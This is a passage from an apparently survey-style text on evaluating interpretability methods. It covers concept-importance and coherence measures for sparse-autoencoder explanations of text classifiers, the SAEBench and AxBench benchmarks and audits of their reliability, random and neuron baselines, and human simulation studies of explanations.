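A user could also keep all of an autoencoder's concepts and sort them. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that does this for 6,144 concepts from an AG News classifier. For example, it can rank concepts by how often the model misclassifies science articles as business when each concept is active. Five PhD students tried the tool and mostly liked the rankings, but some doubted the concepts, partly because they could not reproduce a concept's behaviour with their own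 test sentences.

### Measuring a concept's influence

Recovery accuracy is the share of texts that the model labels the same way when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. It shows whether the concepts together contain enough information to reproduce the model's decisions.

To measure the influence of one concept, Le Bail and colleagues set its value to zero, rebuild the activations again and compare the outputs. The label-flip rate is the share of texts whose predicted label changes. Total variation distance uses the whole list of class probabilities, *p* before the removal and *q* after it:

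TVD = ½ Σ |p_c − q_c|

If the probabilities go from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the distance is 0.2 and the label flips. If they go from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.6, 0.4, 0), the distance is larger, at 0.3, but the label stays the same.

Both measures depend heavily on which texts they are averaged over. Suppose a concept is active in 20 of 1,000 texts, and removing it flips the label in 10 of those 20. Its global importance, averaged over all texts, is 1 per cent, and its conditional importance, averaged over the texts where it is active, is 50 per cent. The distinction comes from medical and social statistics, where researchers separate a treatment's average effect on a whole population from its effect on the people who received it.

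Le Bail and colleagues report conditional importance, because the global figure would penalise specific concepts for being rare. That is reasonable for someone who wants to understand a single decision, but anyone who wants to know what drives most of a model's decisions needs the global figure. Conditional importance also means very little for a concept that is active in only one text, since it is 100 per cent if the concept flips that one prediction.

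### ConceptSim and SentenceSim

ConceptSim measures whether the texts that activate a concept resemble each other. Autoencoder concepts often have tiny positive values that amount to noise, so the researchers first use a clustering method to separate active from inactive texts. They then turn each active text into a vector with a small sentence encoder and average the cosine similarity over all pairs.

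Each concept is weighted by its number of pairs to get one score per method. A concept active in 1,000 texts has 499,500 pairs, and one active in ten texts has 45, so the broad concept counts 11,100 times as much. This prevents a few rare concepts with nearly identical texts from inflating the score, but one or two very broad concepts can determine it.

SentenceSim(k) is the average similarity between texts that share exactly *k* of their five most active concepts. It should rise with *k* if the concepts capture what texts have in common. For Pythia-410M on AG News and IMDB, texts that share all five ClassifSAE concepts are more alike than texts that share all five concepts from any other method tested in the 2025 version, which did not include HI-Concept.

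Both measures inherit the weakness that Paulo and Belrose found in embeddings of whole passages.

### Influence against coherence

This table gives the results for AG News, averaged over the seven models. The flip rates are conditional.

| Method | Recovery accuracy | Label-flip rate | ConceptSim | Share of texts where a concept is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.1% | 2.1% | 0.062 | 100% |
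| ConceptSHAP | 96.9% | 7.5% | 0.129 | 24% |
| HI-Concept | 99.6% | 34.2% | 0.095 | 45% |
| TopK autoencoder | 97.6% | 4.2% | 0.105 | 31% |
| ClassifSAE | 98.4% | 19.8% | 0.149 | 9% |

The averages for the other datasets show the flip rate followed by ConceptSim.

| Method | IMDB | Offensive tweets | Tweet sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 2.6%, 0.299 | 2.5%, 0.208 | 5.2%, 0.118 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.7%, 0.305 | 0.3%, 0.217 | 5.2%, 0.138 |
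| HI-Concept | 29.2%, 0.303 | 6.6%, 0.205 | 14.0%, 0.123 |
| TopK autoencoder | 5.6%, 0.307 | 7.8%, 0.208 | 10.1%, 0.133 |
| ClassifSAE | 10.4%, 0.307 | 9.3%, 0.236 | 14.3%, 0.154 |

On average, HI-Concept has the most influential concepts on AG News and IMDB, and ClassifSAE has the most coherent ones on every dataset except IMDB, where it ties with the ordinary autoencoder. HI-Concept's lead in influence is less consistent than the averages suggest, since HI-Concept and ClassifSAE each have the higher flip rate in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. HI-Concept sometimes wins by a wide margin, with a flip rate of 81 per cent for DeBERTa on AG News, but its flip rate for Llama on IMDB is only 0.5 per cent.

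Le Bail and colleagues switched ClassifSAE's two additions on and off separately, using Pythia-1B on AG News. The joint classifier greatly increased the concepts' effect on the class probabilities. The activity limit mostly improved ConceptSim, which was highest with the limit alone. Using both gave slightly less coherence but much more influence than the limit alone, and the researchers judge this the best compromise. ClassifSAE still beats the ordinary autoencoder on both influence and coherence for AG News and the two sets of tweets, so the two goals don't always conflict.

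HI-Concept's result for GPT-J on IMDB is an extreme case of concepts that matter a great deal but are hard to interpret. Its concepts are active in 74 per cent of reviews on average, and removing one flips 59 per cent of the labels. But the reviews that activate a concept are slightly less alike (0.293) than those for ICA (0.300). ICA's concepts count as active in every review, so its score is roughly what random pairs of reviews would get.

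One example shows how a more specific concept can help explain a classification. Pythia-1B classified a report on Lithuania beating the United States at Olympic basketball as world news. ClassifSAE found two active concepts associated with sport and a third, associated with world news, that responded strongly to "(AFP) AFP", the name of a news agency. The model had apparently learned to associate this agency's reports with world news. HI-Concept's concepts did not help explain the classification, but this is a single example chosen by ClassifSAE's developers.

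### How far the ranking depends on the measures

ClassifSAE comes out ahead of the older methods largely because the comparison uses conditional importance, which counts only the texts where a concept is active. Multiplying each model's average flip rate by its average activity gives a rough estimate of global importance. On AG News, this estimate is about 14 per cent for HI-Concept and around 2 per cent for each of the other four. ClassifSAE's concepts have stronger effects when they are active, but they are active so seldom that removing one changes about as few labels overall as removing an ICA concept.

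The activity figures also suggest that some methods find concepts that mostly duplicate the classes. ConceptSHAP's concepts are active in 24 per cent of AG News texts and 43 per cent of IMDB texts, close to the share of each class in those datasets (a quarter and a half). A concept that just means "sports news" can be faithful, but it doesn't explain why the model chose that label. ClassifSAE's limit discourages such concepts, which probably explains part of its lead on ConceptSim.

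Removing one concept at a time also understates the influence of concepts that duplicate each other. If two concepts each supply enough evidence for "sports", removing either one leaves the prediction unchanged. This may be why ConceptSHAP has a flip rate of zero for three models on IMDB, although its concepts reproduce more than 99 per cent of the models' predictions. For Pythia-1B on AG News, Le Bail and colleagues also removed increasingly large groups of concepts associated with the same class. Removing small groups reduced accuracy less for the ordinary autoencoder than for ClassifSAE, but removing the whole group reduced it by about the same amount for both.

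ConceptSim hardly distinguishes the methods on IMDB, where their averages all lie within 0.01 of each other, perhaps because the encoder's output mainly reflects the fact that every text is a film review. Small differences in flip rate may also be unreliable, since the revised results come from a single random seed. For Pythia-410M on IMDB, ClassifSAE's flip rate was 5.2 per cent in the 2025 version, averaged over three runs, and 16.5 per cent in the revised one. That gap is larger than many of the differences between methods, though chance in training the concepts may not explain all of it, because the researchers retrained the classifier between versions.

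### The surrogate problem

Testing whether concepts reproduce a model's output requires a way to compute an output from the concepts. Kumar and Ahuja call this the surrogate and argue that it should represent the reasoning a person would do with the explanation. ConceptSHAP's surrogate does not meet this requirement. On their image classifier, it needs about 205 million arithmetic operations to turn the concept values into class scores, while a weighted sum needs 200.

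Recovery accuracy has a different weakness. It ignores the weights that an explanation gives its concepts. Kumar and Ahuja tested an explanation with correct directions but random weights, and the version of recovery accuracy that rebuilds the activations stayed at 100 per cent. Their own surrogate uses the weights, but its top label was still right for 97.5 per cent of images. The damage showed only in the average distance between the class probabilities, which they compute with the same formula as total variation distance. It was 0.86 out of a possible 1.

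Tests of seven published methods on this classifier showed the same gap. ICE, a method based on NMF, reproduced the top label for 98.9 per cent of images with an average distance of 0.63. A sparse autoencoder did best, with 99.2 per cent and 0.20. The high recovery accuracies in Le Bail's comparison may therefore coexist with large errors in the probabilities, although nobody has measured this for the text classifiers.

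The surrogate could also affect which method scores highest on influence. ICA and both autoencoders rebuild the activations with a linear formula, while ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept use a two-layer network. In the second half of HI-Concept's training, this network stays fixed while the concept directions can move to where removing a concept changes the network's output most. Some of the flipped labels may reflect a quirk of the rebuilding network instead of the explained model's reliance on the concept. Kumar and Ahuja's weighted sum can't be used to settle this for the Pythia models, GPT-J, Mistral and Llama, because a whole transformer block still follows the layer being explained. A simpler check would be to retrain HI-Concept with a linear rebuilding formula and see how much of its lead remains.

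## Comparing sparse autoencoders with benchmark suites and random baselines

Much of the recent work on discovering concepts consists of small changes to how researchers build or train sparse autoencoders. To find out whether a change helps, they have to tell apart two nearly identical autoencoders, which is harder than telling ICA from HI-Concept. They have usually measured how well an autoencoder rebuilds the activations with a given number of active concepts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an autoencoder with unlimited concepts could rebuild everything perfectly, yet explain nothing, by giving each input its own concept and activating one concept at a time.

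SAEBench is a suite of eight tests. Its developers ran it on more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. The autoencoders had about 4,000 to 65,000 concepts and explained a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B or Pythia-160M, both small open language models.

### What the SAEBench tests do

Sparse probing checks whether a known concept has a single counterpart in the autoencoder. For the concept "this text is in French", the researchers find the autoencoder concept whose average value differs most between French and non-French texts, then train a simple classifier on that concept's value alone. High accuracy means that the autoencoder has isolated French without being trained to find it. Other versions of the test use the best two or five concepts.

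In spurious correlation removal (SCR), researchers train a classifier to recognise a profession from biographies in which profession and gender always coincide, for example where all the doctors are male and all the nurses are female, so it learns to rely on gender. They then set to zero the autoencoder concepts most associated with gender and test the classifier on biographies where gender and profession are unrelated. Suppose the biased classifier gets 60 per cent right, a classifier trained on balanced data gets 90 per cent, and removing ten gender concepts raises the biased one to 66 per cent. This closes 6 of the 30 points between the two classifiers, so the score is 0.2.

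Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several professions. The researchers remove the concepts that matter most to the "doctor" classifier. The score is the accuracy this classifier loses minus the average loss of the other classifiers. If "doctor" loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 2 on average, the score is 0.18.

SAEBench adopts RAVEL, an existing test that edits facts inside the explained model. The test copies selected concept values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". After a clean edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language of Paris. The score averages the success of the intended change (cause) and the absence of side effects (isolation). An edit that changes nothing would therefore score about 0.5, because it fails completely on cause and succeeds completely on isolation.

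Automated interpretation tests the labels given to concepts. A language model writes a label from passages that activate a concept, then uses the label to predict which passages in a new, mixed set activate it. The score is the accuracy of these yes-or-no predictions, which is simpler than Bills and colleagues' token-by-token correlation. Because the passages that don't activate the concept are chosen at random, a label that is too broad, such as "sport" for a concept of basketball, can still score well.

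Karvonen and colleagues found that the Matryoshka autoencoder did best on five of the eight tests in the usual range of sparsity, although it was slightly worse than other types at rebuilding activations. It contains several nested autoencoders, and the smallest must rebuild the activations using only the first few thousand concepts. This design probably helps because it reduces a fault called absorption. For example, an ordinary autoencoder may have a concept for words that start with S that misses 5 per cent of them, because more specific concepts respond to those words instead. The smallest nested autoencoder has no room for many specific concepts, so it has to learn the general ones properly.

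### AxBench and the supervised baselines

SAEBench mainly ranks autoencoders against each other, and its developers acknowledge that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of its tasks. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) was designed to compare autoencoders with simpler methods. It gives each method a concept described in words, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tests it on two tasks using instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2.

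The first task is to detect whether a text contains the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that do. Some of the texts that don't are deliberately misleading because they use a related word in another sense, such as a text about a river bank when the concept is financial banks. The second task is steering, in which the method changes the model's activations to make its answers include the concept. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero makes the score zero. A fluent answer that mentions the concept constantly but ignores the question therefore scores zero.

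The simplest supervised baseline is the difference in means. It takes the average activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. Each supervised method had 144 examples per concept. Other baselines included linear classifiers, further training of the model, and asking for the concept in the prompt.

Prompting was best at steering, followed by further training. Methods that work directly on the activations were best at detection, and the difference in means was among the best of these. Autoencoders did worse than the difference in means on both tasks. This was a poor result for autoencoders with many thousands of concepts, because the difference in means only subtracts one average from another.

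The methods did not get the same information, though. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic labels for an existing set of autoencoders, and represented each concept by the autoencoder direction with that label. If the label was wrong, the autoencoder direction steered towards something else, while the difference in means was computed from new examples of the concept the label described. A poor score for an autoencoder could therefore come from a wrong label or a poor direction.

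*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) tested the other explanation by using a supervised procedure to choose and label the autoencoder's concepts. Autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a form of further training that takes relatively little compute and serves as a reference in AxBench. Many of the directions were evidently good enough, and the automatic labels had limited their performance. But an autoencoder's main advantage over the difference in means is that it can work without labelled examples, and it loses that advantage if it needs them to find the right concept.

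Both AxBench tasks begin with a named concept, and by Peng and colleagues' distinction, autoencoders have least to offer on such tasks. The steering task also measures whether a direction *can* control the output. A direction may do so even if the model hardly ever uses it on ordinary text, and it would then be a misleading explanation of the model despite steering it well.

### How much the scores vary by chance

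A benchmark can only guide improvements if its scores reflect the autoencoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six SAEBench tests, including a newer version of sparse probing that replaces the original five datasets with 113. (Chanin is also one of SAEBench's developers.)

The first check measured the noise in each test by running it five times on one autoencoder with 65,000 concepts, changing only the random seed. The last column of the table shows how far apart two autoencoders' scores must be, with one run each, before the difference is reliable at the 95 per cent level.

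| Test | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one concept | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, five concepts | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, one concept | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
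| SCR, 10 concepts removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 concepts removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The threshold for a significant difference between two autoencoders' scores is about 3.9 times the standard deviation of a single run. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, and with only five runs to estimate the noise, a 95 per cent test requires a gap of 2.78 times that larger standard deviation. On the 113 datasets with five concepts, the threshold is 0.008, so a lead of 0.005 could be noise. For TPP with ten concepts removed, the threshold is about 0.04, which is larger than the average score of 0.025.

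RAVEL's combined score varies much less between runs than the cause and isolation scores it averages. If those two scores varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013 instead of 0.001. They must move in opposite directions, presumably because runs differ in how they trade off making the edit against avoiding side effects. The combined score is therefore the one to compare, and showing that one autoencoder makes stronger edits requires several runs.

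### Scores during training and on known features

A test with low noise can still be consistently wrong. Chanin next trained four deliberately very different autoencoders on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored 28 versions of each saved during training. Most scores rose as training went on, but TPP fell for all four when the test removed 50 or more concepts. SCR fell for two of the four even at the standard setting of ten concepts.

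If an autoencoder's score falls during training, the test may be wrong, because training is supposed to make the autoencoder better. By that score, the best autoencoder is one that has barely learned anything, and a developer misled by it would choose worse designs or stop training too soon. But the score could also be right, since longer training could conceivably mix concepts together while improving the reconstruction, and absorption shows that such trade-offs exist. We need autoencoders of known quality to tell which explanation is correct.

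Chanin used synthetic data in which each activation is a sum of a few directions from a known list of 16,384, so one can match the directions an autoencoder learns with the true ones and compute their average cosine similarity. Across 35 autoencoders, the rank correlation between this similarity and the probing score ranged from 0.49 to 0.87 at the standard setting of 16 concepts, for tasks that involved directions the autoencoder had room to learn. The correlation was −0.03 for TPP at its standard setting. For SCR it was 0.65 with ten concepts removed and −0.64 with 500, so better autoencoders tended to get lower scores at the larger setting. Even with ten removed, a perfect autoencoder built from the true directions scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

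The probing test with 113 datasets performed best. Its scores had little noise, rose with training, and distinguished the four very different autoencoders well, though Chanin could validate only a synthetic version of sparse probing in general. Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real language, so nobody has checked them against known directions in this way. Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP. Matryoshka autoencoders did well on both, so the case for that design now depends on the remaining tests, mainly probing, absorption and RAVEL.

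Even good tests could barely separate similar autoencoders. In a second experiment, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed in one setting, each from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine others, a different variant scored best for each seed. The tests broadly agreed on how to rank very different autoencoders, with an average correlation of 0.44, but hardly agreed on the four similar variants, with an average of 0.08.

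The best test also misses errors in the decoder. When Chanin shuffled an autoencoder's decoder, so that every concept wrote the wrong direction back into the activations, neither probing test detected the change, and the automated interpretation score stayed at 0.79. These tests measure only when a concept is active, which the encoder determines. The score on RAVEL, which uses interventions, fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A researcher who wants to know whether a concept affects the output therefore needs RAVEL or another intervention alongside probing.

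### Autoencoders with random parts

Another way to judge a score is to run the same test on something that should fail it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with three baseline versions, each trained with one part that could not learn freely.

The frozen decoder keeps its random concept directions fixed, so training can only adjust when each concept becomes active and how strongly. The frozen encoder instead fixes the random weights that determine what each concept responds to, so training adjusts only the activation threshold and the directions used to reconstruct the activations. The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions but lets each one move, as long as its cosine similarity with its starting point stays at or above 0.8 (an angle of at most about 37 degrees).

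The study's best-known figures compare ordinary autoencoders with the strongest baseline on each test. The baseline scored slightly lower than the autoencoders on automated interpretation (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on causal editing with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline was strongest on every test, as the results for one type of autoencoder on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B show.

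| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder nearly matches the ordinary autoencoder on probing but is far behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder is close on editing and far behind on probing. No baseline matches the ordinary autoencoder on everything. Over all the layers and models they tested, with three seeds each, Korznikov and colleagues found that ordinary autoencoders were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The baselines are therefore worse overall, but the gaps are much smaller than one would expect if the scores measured the discovery of real concepts.

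Causal editing has a further problem at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, where the trained autoencoders and all their baselines scored between 0.49 and 0.51. An edit that does nothing would also score about 0.5, so the baselines probably came close to the autoencoders at that layer because RAVEL could not measure any of them.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on activations they built from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with some directions much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the directions, at least when the directions occur independently of each other, which they do not in a real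 model.

### How random are the baselines?

The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can be written as 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times a learned direction at right angles to it. The layer has 2,304 dimensions, so the starting direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any particular concept. Training can raise that to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given concept, but 0.6 is still far above the value typical of a random direction.

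They addressed this objection by tightening the limit to 0.95, which leaves a learned part of at most 0.31. The probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so both drop only slightly even when the directions can hardly move.

Chanin's shuffled-decoder baseline freezes the decoder but still trains the encoder. If probing and automated interpretation ignore the decoder, they examine only the trained part. The encoder has to learn to work with random directions, so its high scores are surprising, but they are not the scores of random concepts. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for these two tests, and it did worse. Only about 30 per cent of its concepts reached 0.7 on automated interpretation, where guessing gives 0.5 and trained concepts average 0.90.

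An autoencoder with entirely random weights does worse still. Chanin tested one with its threshold set so that the usual number of concepts was active. It scored 0.69 on automated interpretation against 0.79 for the trained version, 0.74 against 0.86 on sparse probing with five concepts, and 0.29 against 0.70 on RAVEL. Training clearly improves the scores on all three tests. But with 16,000 random concepts to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any topic, so a probing accuracy of 0.74, which looks respectable by itself, can be reached without training the autoencoder.

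We should therefore measure a benchmark score against a random baseline, much as we subtract the no-explanation baseline from a simulation score. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each test. They describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against autoencoders. The results also do not favour older extraction methods such as NMF or ICA, which they did not test. Evaluating those methods on the same tests would require random baselines too.

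The standard tests also don't check whether a concept stays active when someone rewords the text, which users of an explanation would probably take for granted. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured this for TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. As they raised the number of active concepts from 32 to 128, reconstruction improved, but the chance that a rare concept stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 0.65 to 0.50. Rare concepts tend to be only just strong enough to be selected, so a small change in wording lets another concept displace them. Some rare concepts may legitimately track wording, but an explanation that changes with a synonym will be hard to use for predicting the model's behavior.

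### Neurons as a serious baseline

A frozen autoencoder gives a baseline score for a method that is partly random. The neurons-as-concepts baseline skips extraction and treats individual neurons as the concepts. It used to look easy to beat, but several studies from late 2026 suggest it is not.

The new work is about the neurons in a language model's MLPs, the part of each block that processes every token separately. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, bases the 90 per cent estimate on early audits of the model Qwen3-32B, which counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. About 7 per cent of the units had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Cammarata puts the share of interpretable neurons in OpenAI's 2023 study of GPT-2 XL at about 1.7 per cent, by its most generous measure. Part of the difference comes from what counts as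 one job. One neuron responded first to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and finally to "do it yourself". The first and last of these would seem unrelated to a reader who hadn't watched the neuron develop. Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on such choices and on how many weak activations one includes.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer measurements for another Qwen model. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Korznikov's study reported 0.90 for trained autoencoders, but the two figures do not rank neurons above autoencoders, because the studies explained different models and used different passages and, most importantly, different labelling procedures. The researchers also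 replaced the real activations with ones predicted from the descriptions, as Bills and colleagues had proposed. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), of Anthropic, studied what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron adds a fixed direction to the running total that passes from block to block, and its activation determines how much. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, and an automatic description of when it activates doesn't mention John, but its output is consistent. This fits Li and colleagues'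 finding that the words that activate a concept are weak evidence of what it promotes.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers that used labelled examples.

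An explanation made of readable neurons can still be too long to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's work, measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token so that its loss, the error in its predictions, rises by no more than 2.9 per cent. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, which is too many for a reader to take in. Explaining one decision by a classifier may take far fewer neurons, since a classifier only has to choose among a few classes. Arora and colleagues' result that neurons give circuits as small as autoencoders do also suggests this.

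Whether neurons-as-concepts is a fair baseline depends largely on where the researcher cuts the explained model. SAEBench's autoencoders explain the residual stream, the running total between blocks. Each position in the residual stream collects contributions from many MLP neurons, so the 2026 findings give no reason to expect single positions to be readable there. If neurons-as-concepts does badly at this cut, that isn't evidence against the neurons that Cammarata and the others studied. A fair comparison would use the activations inside an MLP and train the autoencoder on the same activations. Li and colleagues did this and found that neurons came last, but they used a very small model and did not use the newer kind of descriptions.

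The neuron baseline needs to be designed as carefully as the method it is compared with. The plain version keeps every activation, including the many weak ones that Tigges and colleagues could switch off with little effect, and it treats a neuron's positive and negative sides as one concept. Splitting the two sides, ignoring weak activations and describing what a neuron adds to the output would make the baseline stronger. An autoencoder that beats only the plain version may do so because it handles activations better, not because it finds better concepts.

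## Comparing by asking people to predict a model

A concept can pass every test in SAEBench without helping anyone predict what the model will do. Simulation tests directly measure how much a concept helps people make these predictions.

In *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) gave an early version of this idea, calling a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". They tested only three people, who each answered 21 questions about which of two groups of images a new image belonged to.

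### Forward and counterfactual simulation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two such tasks. In one, called forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output.

In counterfactual simulation, the person knows the model's output for one input and considers a change to that input. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person says what would have to change for the model to give a desired answer. In later experiments, the researchers usually change the input and the person predicts the new output. For example, the person might predict whether the biography classifier would still answer "dentist" if "dental procedures" became "cosmetic procedures".

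In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) used both tasks to find out what makes a model hard to simulate. Their models were short lists of rules about which foods or medicines suit an alien, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report on these experiments, measures how much each kind of complexity slowed people down. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds, and each extra rule added about one. Repeating terms made no significant difference. Accuracy hardly changed with the number of concepts, presumably because people took the time they needed. The researchers had not expected people to take longer when a concept had its own name than when its definition was written into the rules, but they took 8 to 13 seconds longer.

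Readers of a concept-based explanation also have to learn new concepts, so they may have similar difficulty. But Lage's participants could see the whole model and only had to follow its rules, whereas readers of an explanation of a language model have to work out how an incomplete account applies to a new text.

### Hase and Bansal's experiment

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tried to isolate how much explanations help people predict a model. It used two small neural classifiers, one that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicts from a table of personal data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 usable tests and 2,166 answers.

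None of the five methods they compared is concept-based:

- LIME approximates the model around one input by a weighted sum, and shows the five most important words or variables with their weights.
- Anchor gives a rule that makes the prediction very likely, such as the presence of a certain word.
- Decision Boundary changes the input step by step until the prediction flips.
- Prototype shows a known example that the model treats as similar.
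- Composite combines the other four.

The Prototype method needs a classifier built for the purpose, so participants in that group predicted a slightly different model from the others.

In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the correct labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input, the model's prediction for it and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

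Each part of this design helps keep people from scoring well without understanding the model. In the first round, people predict without explanations, which gives a baseline. They don't see explanations for the test inputs either, because an explanation can reveal the answer. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability. In the counterfactual test, people can still see an explanation, but it is for the original input.

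Hase and Bansal also balanced the test inputs so that the model was right on half of them. The review classifier is about 81 per cent accurate, so on ordinary reviews, someone who ignored the model and judged every review correctly would match its output about 81 per cent of the time. On the balanced set, the same strategy scores 50 per cent. Participants had to answer every question, because otherwise a method that explains only a few easy cases would look better than it is.

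### Small gains and misleading ratings

The table shows how many percentage points each method added to participants' accuracy. The first two columns split the answers by type of data and the last two split the same answers by type of test.

| | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
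| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two gains were statistically significant: LIME on tabular data, with a 95 per cent interval of 2 to 20 points, and Prototype in counterfactual tests, with an interval of 1 to 18. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. Each way of splitting the answers involves ten comparisons, so the correction would require a p-value below 0.005, and the two p-values were 0.014 and 0.032. On text, no method clearly helped, but the intervals extend 9 to 13 points either side of the estimates, so useful gains are still possible.

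Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system had made its prediction. On tabular data they gave Composite 5.10, second only to LIME, although it raised their accuracy by 0.3 points. On text they rated LIME highest, at 4.78, and it raised their accuracy by 1 point. Hase and Bansal also compared ratings with individual answers in the counterfactual test. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for tabular data was almost the same. Ratings and accuracy could still be modestly related, but researchers can't rely on ratings alone to tell whether an explanation is good.

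One pair of reviews shows how an explanation can fail in this test. The classifier judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. It judged the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", to be negative. Anchor explained the first prediction by the word "bittersweet", which is no help once that word is gone. Only 7 of 13 answers were right after the explanations, and no method improved on the earlier round. (An algorithm made the alterations, and Hase and Bansal concede that no real reviewer would write many of the results.)

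Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object to the before-and-after order. Participants saw the same test inputs twice, first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for part of any gain. But all the groups had the same practice, so it should distort the comparison between methods less than it distorts the gains themselves. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still uses this order, which is harmless if the predictor is a program that keeps no memory of the first round.

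*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) gave participants more chance to learn by letting them edit texts while studying the examples and see how the model's prediction and the explanation changed. They still predicted the model's outputs on new texts only slightly better than guessing, and explanations did not improve their accuracy. This was true even for linear models that add up a weight for each word, which researchers usually consider easy to interpret.

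### When the explanation gives the answer away

Some explanations, such as a sentence that a model writes to justify its answer, make sense only alongside the text they explain, so researchers can't withhold them at test time. This can cause a problem called label leakage, where an explanation reveals the model's output without explaining the reasons for it. For example, anyone can predict the output from the sentence "The answer is B".

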